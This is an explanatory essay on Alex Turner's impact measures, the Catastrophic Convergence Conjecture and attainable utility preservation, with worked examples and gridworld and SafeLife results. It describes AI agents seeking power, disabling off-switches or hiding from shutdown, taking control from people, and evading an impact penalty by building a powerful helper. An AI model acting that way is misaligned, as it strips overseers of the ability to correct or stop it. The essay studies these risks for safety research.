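# Alex Turner's Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture and his later doubts about impact measures and power-seeking theorems

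## Impact measures and Turner's definition of impact

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes things that matter, so that designers can penalise an AI system for large effects. In AI safety research it serves as a backstop, because it may be possible to define what counts as doing too much even if nobody can specify exactly what a powerful system ought to do. Alex Turner's work on the subject led him to a theory of what "impact" is, and then to the Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture (a claim about why AI with the wrong goal would end in disaster), a penalty method called attainable utility preservation, and a set of theorems on power-seeking. From 2022 on, he publicly expressed doubts about much of this work.

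Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the *Alex Turner* page of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He did the early work as a doctoral student at Oregon State University and posted much of it on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout.

The central text is TurnTrout's *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of fifteen illustrated posts. It ran from September 2019 to the end of February 2020 and took him, by his own estimate, about 700 hours. The opening post, also titled *Reframing Impact*, outlines the three parts that follow. The first, "What is impact?", addresses why people think some things are big deals. The second, "How agents impact each other", addresses why capable, goal-directed AIs have an incentive to affect people catastrophically by default. The third, "Regularizing impact", addresses how one might build agents that lack this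 incentive (to regularise, in statistics, is to add a penalty that discourages extreme solutions).

### A robot, a room and a vase

Turner models situations such as a robot having to cross a room with a vase in the middle as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of states (where the robot is, whether the vase is whole), actions (step forward, step left, stay put), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action; in Turner's early work it represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more total discounted reward in expectation.

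Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the far side, and γ is 0.9. Going straight through the vase takes three steps, so the discounted reward is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going around it takes five steps, which reduces the reward to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The optimal policy breaks the vase because the designer left the vase out of the reward function and discounting favors the shorter route. Krakovna, Turner and Bloom (2020) use a similar example in their reference entry on impact measures, in which the optimal policy for crossing a room makes a huge mess on the way.

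The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the rug and the cat would need penalties too, and for a system that acts in the world at large it is hard to see where the list would end. Turner hoped to avoid writing such a list. It seemed hard to get an AI to do exactly what people want, and easier to identify and penalise actions that are obviously a "big deal". An AI given a rough description of the task and a good penalty might then still do useful work.

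How much to expect from an impact measure depends on the machine. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described a practical aim, which is to stop a robot from breaking things in a place where breakages are permanent. He also described a far more ambitious aim, which is to get something pretty good out of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) even though nobody can write an objective that captures every nuance of what people want from it.

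*Reframing Impact* pursued an ambitious version of the impact measure, which Turner called the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". The appendix defends this claim against three alternatives. The first is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value. Turner objected that a safeguard is needed for when the main plan fails, and value learning is the main plan, so a safeguard that relies on it would fail too. He was keener on corrigibility, roughly an AI's openness to correction, but an agent that moves fast enough could leave people unable to correct it. He thought quantilizers came closest. These agents pick at random from the better plans in some base distribution instead of always choosing the best one. However, somebody still has to supply a base distribution that is safe to sample from,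 and once the agent is already powerful, a larger share of its plans could be catastrophic.

Other writers also considered more modest uses for impact measures. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* includes a safety protocol for testing potentially dangerous AIs and a cap on the influence of early systems with limited tasks.

### What goes wrong when one counts changes in the world

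This all requires a definition of a "big deal", and the natural starting point is to measure how much the physical world changes, for example when a vase breaks. One could add up how far the particles moved, or count the objects that turned into other kinds of object, which is close to what Turner proposed in 2018.

Such measures can overstate or understate how much an event matters to people. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of material but harms nobody, while the same bomb in a town ruins lives. Jumbling the stars in a region nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously without any loss to people. Losing your keys matters to you but barely changes the world, since the keys are still intact a few streets away. Turner gave himself three minutes to list cases that a count of object changes would get wrong, and came up with about a dozen, including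 failing a critical exam, having your heart broken and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem fine.

Turner had already found a worse problem, which was that the penalty could give an agent bad incentives. If the agent is penalized for every effect on the world, whoever causes it, it has a reason to stop people from breaking vases and from doing much else. Turner called this clinginess. If the penalty exempts effects that other people cause, the agent has a reason to get other people to break the vases, which he called scapegoating. Measuring impact by comparing the world with how it would otherwise have been causes another problem. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, to keep the world the same.

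On 1 October 2019, Turner turned these complaints into a general argument, framed as a dilemma, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). Any measure of change in the world needs a description of what the world contains, such as particles or vases. If people's sense of impact shifted with that description, confusion about what things are made of should confuse their sense of impact too, yet a $20,000 bonus feels just as big to someone who has temporarily forgotten all physics. If their sense of impact rested on a fixed description instead, it should not change when they come to see the world differently. But a reader of physics textbooks who concludes that there are only particles, and so no such thing as love, may no longer be able to tell what is a big deal. Turner said this had happened to him two years earlier, and that his sense of impact came back when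 the crisis ended. He thought he had temporarily lost track of whether anything was worth wanting.

This is fairly persuasive as a point about psychology, though the crisis example relies on one man's memory. If it is read as a criticism of earlier research, it needs Turner's own caveat that nobody had claimed the state-based measures explained human intuitions. Researchers designed those measures to work as penalties. The desert and keys examples show that such a penalty would match what people care about only by luck.

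### Impact as a change in attainable utility

Turner's own account begins with a story about the Pebblehoarders, simple robots on the planet Pebblia whose moral concern is collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder knows to be worthless. To a Pebblehoarder, the universe now feels dead and empty, while a human who hears the news is unmoved. If people are being tortured on a faraway planet, Iniron, humans want to help, but the Pebblehoarders don't, since no pebbles are at stake. In each case, humans and Pebblehoarders react differently to the same physical facts because they want different things.

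Impact also depends on a person's vantage point. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a very big deal to a commuter who is running late and to hardly anyone else. The same post treats impact as relative to expectations. If people had grown up expecting the sun to explode, the explosion would not be news to them, but learning that it was not going to happen would be a big deal.

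The answer came in the next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*. When people judge whether something affects them, Turner proposed, they ask: "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" That ability is attainable utility, or AU: how well an agent could achieve a given goal from where it now stands. In an MDP it has an exact form. For a goal with reward function *R*, the attainable utility at state *s* is the expected discounted reward of the best policy from there on:

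$$V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\Big]$$

The impact of an event on an agent is the agent's attainable utility after the event minus the attainable utility it had expected. Attainable utility is closer to the money you could make in the coming year if you made the best possible choices than to the money already in your account.

In the room example, γ is still 0.9. The vase's owner wants flowers standing in a vase, an outcome worth 1. This takes one step if the vase is intact, but ten if it is broken, because the owner has to go out and buy another. A neighbour wants only to reach the bus stop, which is four steps away.

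| Goal | Vase whole | Robot breaks the vase | Fire kills everyone in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: flowers in a vase | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Neighbour: reach the bus stop | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

The broken vase has an impact of −0.55 on the owner and zero on the neighbour. The fire harms both, and would do so whatever they wanted, unless they wanted nothing at all. Turner calls a loss like the owner's *value impact*, because it matters to agents with particular goals, and a loss like the fire's *objective impact*, because it matters to nearly any agent in that position. An asteroid strike on Earth is objective impact for everyone there, including visiting Pebblehoarders, who would die and could no longer collect pebbles, but it would not matter to Pebblehoarders on their home planet. Most events mix the two kinds of impact. A promotion brings a post that you in particular care about,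 as well as money, which is useful for almost any goal. Impact can also be an improvement, as the promotion is, since the definition covers any change in what an agent can achieve.

If impact on people is change in their ability to get what they want, then measuring it seems to require knowing what they want, and Turner had promised a safeguard that did not depend on that knowledge. Value impact does not avoid this problem, but objective impact might, because an event that affects nearly every goal alike can be detected without knowing which goal is the right one.

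Readers objected to the definition in the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*. One struggled to read it as anything but a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but replied that almost all earlier writing on the subject had failed even to acknowledge that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want, and that saying the obvious thing would set up the rest of the series. A commenter named Slider asked whether a taxi driver experiences impact when a passenger announces the address, since the driver's plans change completely even though one address is as good as another. Another reader imagined someone vaporising a distant planet whose inhabitants' joys and sufferings exactly cancel out. Nobody's prospects would change, but it would still feel like a big deal.

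To both, Turner replied that this was the feeling of learning something, and that he was pointing at a different feeling. This is a fair way to define a word, but it makes the psychological claim hard to test, because any report of a big deal that leaves attainable utility unchanged can be classed as the other feeling. The evidence for the claim was also thin. Turner worked mostly from thought experiments, quizzed his friends, and said that the intuitions had carried over for the 20 or so people he had shown the first part. He allowed that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like himself, but didn't think that would ruin the project, since his goal was a usable measure, and a discovery about human universals would be a bonus.

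Even so, when Turner finished the series in 2020, he gave 95% credence to the claim that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, the highest of the seven credences he listed. In a 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, which was mostly about his mistakes, he still thought the series had correctly inferred our intuitions about what "impact" means. But he could be right about people's intuitions and still have no formula that keeps a powerful AI in check.

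### The attainable utility landscape

So far we have considered one agent and one goal at a time. Turner calls the attainable utilities of many goals and agents, taken together, the AU landscape. Settlers choosing a site look at the soil, the river and the ore in the hills, each of which roughly indicates how well some later goal would go. Farming the land raises some attainable utilities, and fouling the river lowers others. When the sea covers a forest, the prospects of survival there fall for deer and rise for fish. People usually picture the state of the world and then ask what they can do with it, whereas the AU landscape starts with what agents can do and treats the physical details as background.

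Turner proved that, in finite, deterministic environments, the attainable utility landscape loses no information. The environment determines the attainable utility of every goal at every state, and its structure can be reconstructed from the attainable utilities of only as many reward functions as there are states. With ten states and four actions, that means 100 numbers instead of a table of 400. The landscape therefore differs from the world state only in emphasis, so Turner's case for it has to rest on that emphasis being more useful.

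Turner also proved that opportunity cost exists in an environment exactly when some state offers more than one possible future, meaning that the agent has a real choice. For example, suppose purple, black and green are three places in a row, and an agent at black can step either way. A reward of 1 for reaching purple is worth 0.9 from black, which is one step away, but 0.81 if the agent moves to green, which is two steps away. An agent that makes real choices therefore cannot leave every attainable utility unchanged, so an impact penalty has to depend on the size of the change.

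Many different goals can also make the same intermediate steps useful, which Turner calls instrumental convergence. For example, someone who wants to get quickly to a random spot on the globe will usually start at the airport. Having money and staying alive also help with many goals. Such things raise an agent's attainable utility for a wide range of goals at once, which is what Turner means by gaining power.

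## The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture

Turner's conjecture, stated in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." In other words, if a very capable AI has a goal that differs from what people want, the best way to achieve that goal will usually be disastrous for them. The AI takes power because power helps it achieve its goal, and people lose out even if it has nothing against them.

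### The wording, phrase by phrase

Turner calls a reward function an *unaligned goal* unless all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future. Formally, there is some γ* below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount rate γ between γ* and 1.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 3. If γ is 0.7, waiting is worth 3 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.50, so the agent does better to take the 1. Waiting is worth more for every γ between about 0.80 and 1, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy is what a very patient agent would follow, which matters here because the benefits of power often take a while to arrive.

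A reward function is unaligned if even one of its Blackwell-optimal policies is bad. A reward function that assigns zero to everything is therefore unaligned, because every policy is optimal for it, including terrible ones.

The phrase *tend to have* leaves room for exceptions. Turner explained it by saying that, realistically, power-seeking is the reason to worry about catastrophe at all. On AXRP in 2021, he said that only a very small set of objective functions would lead to a non-catastrophic outcome, though he doubted that maximising an objective was a good model of human goals.

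The conjecture is about *optimal policies*, so it does not directly describe what a real, imperfect system will do. Turner also restricted it to agents that optimise a reward function in the real world or in some other sufficiently complex environment with several agents. This excludes simple games like Tic-Tac-Toe, where the optimal policy is harmless.

The conjecture attributes catastrophe to power-seeking incentives. In familiar stories of AI going wrong, a machine escapes confinement, refuses to let anyone switch it off, or takes over the world to make paperclips. Turner pointed out that in each case the machine becomes more able to achieve its goal.

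The conjecture concerns how an AI actually affects people, which Turner calls impact alignment, rather than whether it is trying to do what they want, which is intent alignment. A well-meaning AI could still harm a patient by misjudging a drug dose. Turner first worded the conjecture in terms of "outer alignment", roughly whether the training objective is the right one, but later called this a mistake and changed the post.

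### Why agents with other goals would take control

Turner calls something a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An *objective catastrophe* does this to many agents at once. After a large enough asteroid strike, for example, no human or AI can survive, look at blue things or build red cubes. The agents don't have to be present. Breaking an empty fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there.

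A catastrophe in this sense need not be the worst thing that could happen. Turner agreed with a comment on the post by Andrew Jacob Sauer, who observed that an asteroid strike would at least end torture, whereas an AI that wanted to harm people could do far worse. Sauer added that if such an AI were about to escape, the best option would be to release a paperclip maximiser to stop it, even though this would make a catastrophe nearly certain.

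To show how an AI could cause an objective catastrophe without meaning any harm, Turner imagined two agents, Ogre and Giant, who each get reward for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because each agent's reward depends on its own power. Two people who each want as much coffee as possible for themselves compete for the same reason.

Most goals Ogre might use power to pursue require resources. Giant can use those resources too, and has reason to keep Ogre away from them. Each therefore gains power by dethroning the other. They would be aligned only if they wanted the same kinds of futures, which takes more than matching reward functions.

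Most agents do not pursue power for its own sake, but Turner thought that competition for resources would usually set them against each other anyway. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most goals, the future that would come about by default is not the best one, so control over the future helps.
2. Control depends on resources such as land, energy and money, which two agents often cannot both use. Beyond some point, an agent gains power only by pushing others down.
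3. Most goals include no concern for others, so an agent pursuing one of them optimally has no reason to stop at that point.
4. A capable enough agent therefore takes control from people, who lose the ability to achieve almost anything.
5. As long as people keep control of the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
6. Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.
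7. If an optimal policy is catastrophic for people, then, power-seeking is the reason.

Turner wrote that the conjecture follows from two sub-claims, one about people keeping control (step 5) and one about agents taking it (step 6). These support only step 7, the conclusion about why catastrophes happen when they do. To establish how often an unaligned goal leads to catastrophe, Turner needs the first four steps, where he relied on his theorems about power-seeking.

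The one-sentence version conflates the two claims, and another commenter, Joe Collman, thought this would mislead people. Collman compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but having oxygen wouldn't save them, because the vacuum would kill them anyway. Collman suggested making Turner's intended meaning the official wording: for goals that are not evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is why. The difference matters for Turner's remedy, an AI that pursues its goal without gaining power, because such an AI is safe only if no other cause of catastrophe remains once the incentive to gain power is gone.

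### The exceptions, and what would count against the claim

Turner granted several exceptions. If doing nothing is the only optimal policy for a reward function, the goal is unaligned but causes no catastrophe. (A commenter called Pattern replied that giving such a goal to the system that deflects asteroids could be catastrophic, though the harm would then come from whoever gave it that goal.) An "evil" reward function that rewards harming people for its own sake has a catastrophic optimal policy, but the harm is the goal rather than a by-product of seeking power.

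Accidents are another exception. An AI could mismanage the power grid and trigger a nuclear war without any plan to gain power. Turner's claim is about the pressures that make a catastrophic policy *optimal*, and blunders usually aren't optimal.

He also set aside structural risk, meaning the wider consequences of many parties deploying such systems, and considered only a single smart AI acting on the world. This leaves out some large dangers. For example, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power artificial superintelligence would confer and the easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI gets out of control.

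The conjecture has so many exceptions that the words "tend to" may make it impossible to refute, partly because Turner never specified which goals he was counting. Most possible reward functions look nothing like a task that a company would give an AI, so a tendency among all reward functions might not hold among those tasks. Testing how often catastrophe follows therefore requires choosing a group of goals first. It would count against the conjecture if a large share of the unaligned goals in that group had optimal policies that leave people in control.

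The claim about causes is easier to test, at least in principle. It would be less plausible if many ordinary, non-evil goals had optimal policies that ruined people's prospects without increasing the agent's power. The test is whether the agent would still cause the harm if doing so gave it no new abilities. Without this test, a defender could describe almost any harm as the removal of an obstacle, and the conjecture would be impossible to refute but would predict very little.

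### Fragile values and robust prospects

An obvious objection to Turner's definition is that anything is a catastrophe for some goal. If an agent values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, then tying one shoe is a catastrophe for it. Human goals might be just as easy to ruin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that human values are complicated and fragile. In his example, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom, so it replays a single optimised experience forever.

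Turner accepted that human values are fragile but denied that human attainable utility is fragile too. He argued that people can build a better future if they have energy, time, resources and competence, and that an arbitrary event, such as losing to an AI at Go, does not take away that ability. One reason is that much of what people care about roughly adds up across space and time, so a bad event in one place does not stop them from improving things in another. The other is that people tend to care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history. If their goals were as delicate as the shoe-hater's, learning that a particular thing had happened long ago would partially spoil the universe for them forever, which Turner found unrealistic.

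Some years later, Martín Soto commented that he found it quite realistic. He argued that people feel this way about the Holocaust, and that a large enough sum of past suffering might be very hard for any good future to outweigh. This is a reasonable description of how people judge history, but it does little to weaken Turner's point. Attainable utility is about how well things could still go, and people who think the past was terrible can still achieve a great deal.

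I think Turner is right that the two ideas are compatible. Fragility of value becomes a problem when something with values slightly different from ours is in control, and step 5 concerns a future in which people are still in control.

This reply is weaker on another case he raised, in which an event traumatises people so badly that they can no longer get what they want, while trout and AIs are unaffected. That looks like a catastrophe specific to humans. Turner answered that such people would also be worse at surviving or building red cubes, so they have lost power in general. That is fair, but people can lose power in this way without any AI gaining it. The broader the notion of losing power, the more the argument depends on step 6, the claim that agents would do this to people only for the sake of their own power.

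### Harm that is neither the aim nor a route to power

Step 6 relies on dividing catastrophes into those that a goal rewards directly, as an evil goal does, and those that it rewards indirectly, through power-seeking. Turner thought this division seemed to exist, but noted that Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, had offered intuitions against it.

Some cases fit neither side. Suppose an AI gets reward for producing a chemical, and the fastest process gives off fumes that slowly poison the atmosphere. The AI is indifferent to the poisoning, which gives it no new abilities. It would run the plant the same way on an empty planet. On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna said that many of the potentially catastrophic things an advanced AI might do could be seen as side effects, a category that includes both the fumes and the broken vase.

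A defender of the conjecture could reply that the AI would have to gain power before it could poison the whole atmosphere, because a large enough plant needs a great deal of land, energy and protection from hostile neighbours. This may often be true, but it makes power a precondition of the harm, and an AI that started with such a plant would not need to gain more power.

### Do random goals favour taking over?

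The first four steps depend on instrumental convergence, and philosophers have since examined its scope. In *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the version defended by Nick Bostrom, who had argued that it gives us reason to expect existential catastrophe by default if we build a superintelligence. Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

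A simple example shows why agents tend to prefer having more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three, and how much the agent likes each of the four outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so it picks the second door with probability 3/4.

The bias against chance appears when an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, with its liking for each outcome drawn from the same bell curve. The coin toss is worth the average of two draws, so it is extremely good or extremely bad less often than a certain outcome. It is the best option about 30% of the time, against about 35% for each certain outcome.

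These biases are real, but they fall well short of establishing step 4. An AI that runs a warehouse could keep its options open by saving money and staying on good terms with its customers. If it attacked them, it would lose every option that depends on their cooperation. It would also leave the outcome largely to chance, which the first bias counts against. Turner's argument needs the further premise that people lose control under the choice that keeps the most options open. Gallow concluded that the biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

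The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the idea. He found at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thought it might have little predictive value, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He thought the claim was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This helps Turner's case, since his conjecture is about very capable agents. An AI that was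 certain to win would risk little by fighting, so the warehouse example would have less force. The conjecture's predictive value therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage the AI would have.

### Turner's credence and his later notice

When he finished the series, Turner gave the conjecture 70% credence, and he made the remark about Krakovna's intuitions alongside that figure. He was 75% confident that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning (training by reward) on arbitrary reward signals would generally try to take over the world.

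Turner later added a notice to the top of the copy of the post on his own website. In it, he warns that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that he says can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. He wrote that in many cases a reward signal is more like a learning rate for each piece of data, because it affects how strongly an experience changes the system and doesn't necessarily make the system want reward.

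The notice undermines any direct inference from the conjecture to trained AI, but it does not refute the conjecture as a statement about reward functions and their optimal policies. Even if every unaligned reward function had a catastrophic optimal policy, a system trained with one of them might not pursue that reward and might never come close to the optimal policy.

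## Attainable utility preservation, its tests and Turner's later verdict

If the conjecture is right, designers might be able to avoid catastrophe without knowing what people want, by penalizing an AI for gaining power. Turner's method for this is attainable utility preservation (AUP). He introduced it in September 2018, before he had worked out the conjecture that later became its main justification, and he first tested it on much smaller problems than an AI takeover.

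### How the penalty works

The designer gives the agent a task reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent uses only to compute the penalty and never has to pursue. These goals can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well it could achieve the goal if it did nothing for that step. It averages the absolute differences, multiplies the average by a number λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from its task reward:

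$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*,*a*) is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as it could.

Suppose a robot can reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will stay stuck, or more slowly by going around it.

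| | Do nothing | Push the crate | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Auxiliary goal 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Auxiliary goal 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Auxiliary goal 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average absolute change | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

When λ is 0.1, pushing scores 0.96 and going around scores 0.90, so the robot pushes. When λ is 1, the scores are 0.63 and 0.87, so it goes around. It switches at λ = 0.3, where both options score 0.89. Above λ = 27, the penalty outweighs the reward even for going around, so the robot stays where it is.

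The auxiliary goals don't have to mention crates. The method relies on a stuck crate interfering with many goals, including whatever the designer really wanted. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote his first paper on AUP, and that looking for one led him to the power-seeking theorems.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from hiding from people who are about to shut it down. Doing nothing would leave the agent unable to achieve anything, so hiding increases what it can achieve.

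AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the current moment. If it instead compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent could have the same reason to undo its own work as Filan's cancer-curing agent. For example, a robot that earns reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

That choice also has a drawback, which Krakovna illustrates with an example. A robot opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless somebody closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot is penalized for closing it. Turner told AXRP that he could imagine practical fixes but had no clean general one.

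### Five gridworlds

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method in five tiny grid environments. In Options, the agent can trap a crate in a corner on the way to its goal. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the run. Offset uses the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

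The agent earned 1 for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent couldn't observe this deduction. By default, it had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random rewards to the states. The researchers compared AUP with an ordinary reward-maximising agent, variants of AUP that each changed one design choice, and relative reachability, Krakovna's earlier method, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

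| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
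| Ordinary agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The only agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. The version without a model disabled its off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. The goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now, and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch afterward. The agent therefore registers a change of only 1, although the real choice is between 250 and nothing.

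As few as five random goals were enough in Options. Turner and colleagues argued that if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The experiment is therefore good evidence for those two design choices but does little to show that attainable utility is a better thing to measure than reachability.

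### SafeLife

The next test, SafeLife, was much harder. It is a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, and disturbing them doesn't change its reward. The games have billions of possible states, and a disturbance can spread long after the agent has moved on.

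A random reward for every state would be far too hard to learn in such a large environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each view of the grid to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase that number and then trained on the real task with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1, without being told anything about green cells.

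The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

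An agent with a cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, disturbed fewer green cells than an AUP agent on two of the tasks where little changed by itself. But it earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

The 28% figure probably makes AUP look better than it is, because the researchers tuned their settings on that task. In a separate run over other random levels of the same task, AUP with the default settings had just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of its reward. In the main comparison, the researchers also scored the agents on the same levels used to train them. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they raised λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

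It is still surprising that one arbitrary goal worked so well. The researchers suspected that destroying a pattern makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so the damage can be detected using almost any single goal. However, the results only cover side effects comparable to breaking a vase. SafeLife has no people from whom an agent could take control, so applying AUP to a takeover requires a separate argument.

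### A version for superhuman agents

Turner made that argument in February 2020, starting with an ideal version of the method that he described only in words. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for how much its actions change its power. An agent tasked with making paperclips would not copy itself or build lots of factories, but it could make its existing production somewhat more efficient. It would not need a list of valuable objects or a way to work out which distant storms it had caused, because it would consider only its own abilities.

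The case for the safety of attainable utility preservation rests on the conjecture. If catastrophe comes from incentives to gain power, an agent without those incentives has no reason to cause one. Turner gave 85% credence to the claim that the ideal version of the method prevents catastrophe, assuming the conjecture is true. Multiplying this by his 70% credence in the conjecture gives about 60% that both hold. Any exception to the conjecture, such as the chemical plant's poisonous fumes, is also a gap in the method's protection.

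Turner then looked for a formula. He first considered using survival as the only auxiliary goal, since nearly every way of gaining power also helps an agent stay switched on. But a clever agent could build a machine that limited its ability to survive whenever it tried to pursue survival, and then gain as much power as it liked for its real goal. His fix was to penalise the agent for becoming more able to achieve *its own* goal, on the grounds that this is what it wants power for. After several adjustments, the penalty was:

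$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R\mid\varnothing],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is how much better the agent could pursue its goal after the action than after doing nothing. The denominator is how much the agent loses by idling for a step. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent can earn a total reward of 10 if it first seizes a factory, but only 8 if it idles for a step. Seizing the factory raises its prospects from 8 to 10, and idling loses it 2, so the penalty is the full λ. Making one paperclip earns reward immediately and leaves its later prospects at 8, so there is no penalty.

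Turner proposed starting with a large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. Suppose a useful plan earns 0.5 and gains one unit of power, while a catastrophic plan earns 1 and gains ten. The agent begins to act when λ drops just below 0.5, and it would prefer the catastrophic plan only if λ fell below about 0.06. This margin is comfortable, provided that the formula measures power correctly and the designers stop lowering λ in time.

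Turner was much less sure of the formula than of the idea. He was 65% confident that, for superhuman agents, penalising increases in an agent's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalising increases in its ability to achieve other goals. He was also 65% confident that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for less capable agents across an extremely wide range of real tasks. He was only 25% confident that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, even setting aside whether a trained system would end up with the goal its designers specified.

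His evidence for the new formula came from one gridworld, Correction, where the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. The simpler version without a model had resisted at any λ up to 1. Krakovna objected that this was far from enough evidence, and that the SafeLife results, which used an auxiliary reward unrelated to the task, were unlikely to transfer. Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife, but said it was meant for a different problem.

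Krakovna's strongest example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The resulting pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, so the formula would penalise it for reading biology textbooks but not for killing most people on Earth. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could then repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or find better steel. Turner called these good questions but still thought the idea had some merit.

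### Power held by a helper

The main technical objection came from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who wrote a series of posts about subagents. AUP measures what the agent itself can do. An agent could build a very powerful helper that pursues the agent's goal and also restrains the agent. The agent's own measured abilities would then barely change, so the penalty would stay close to zero.

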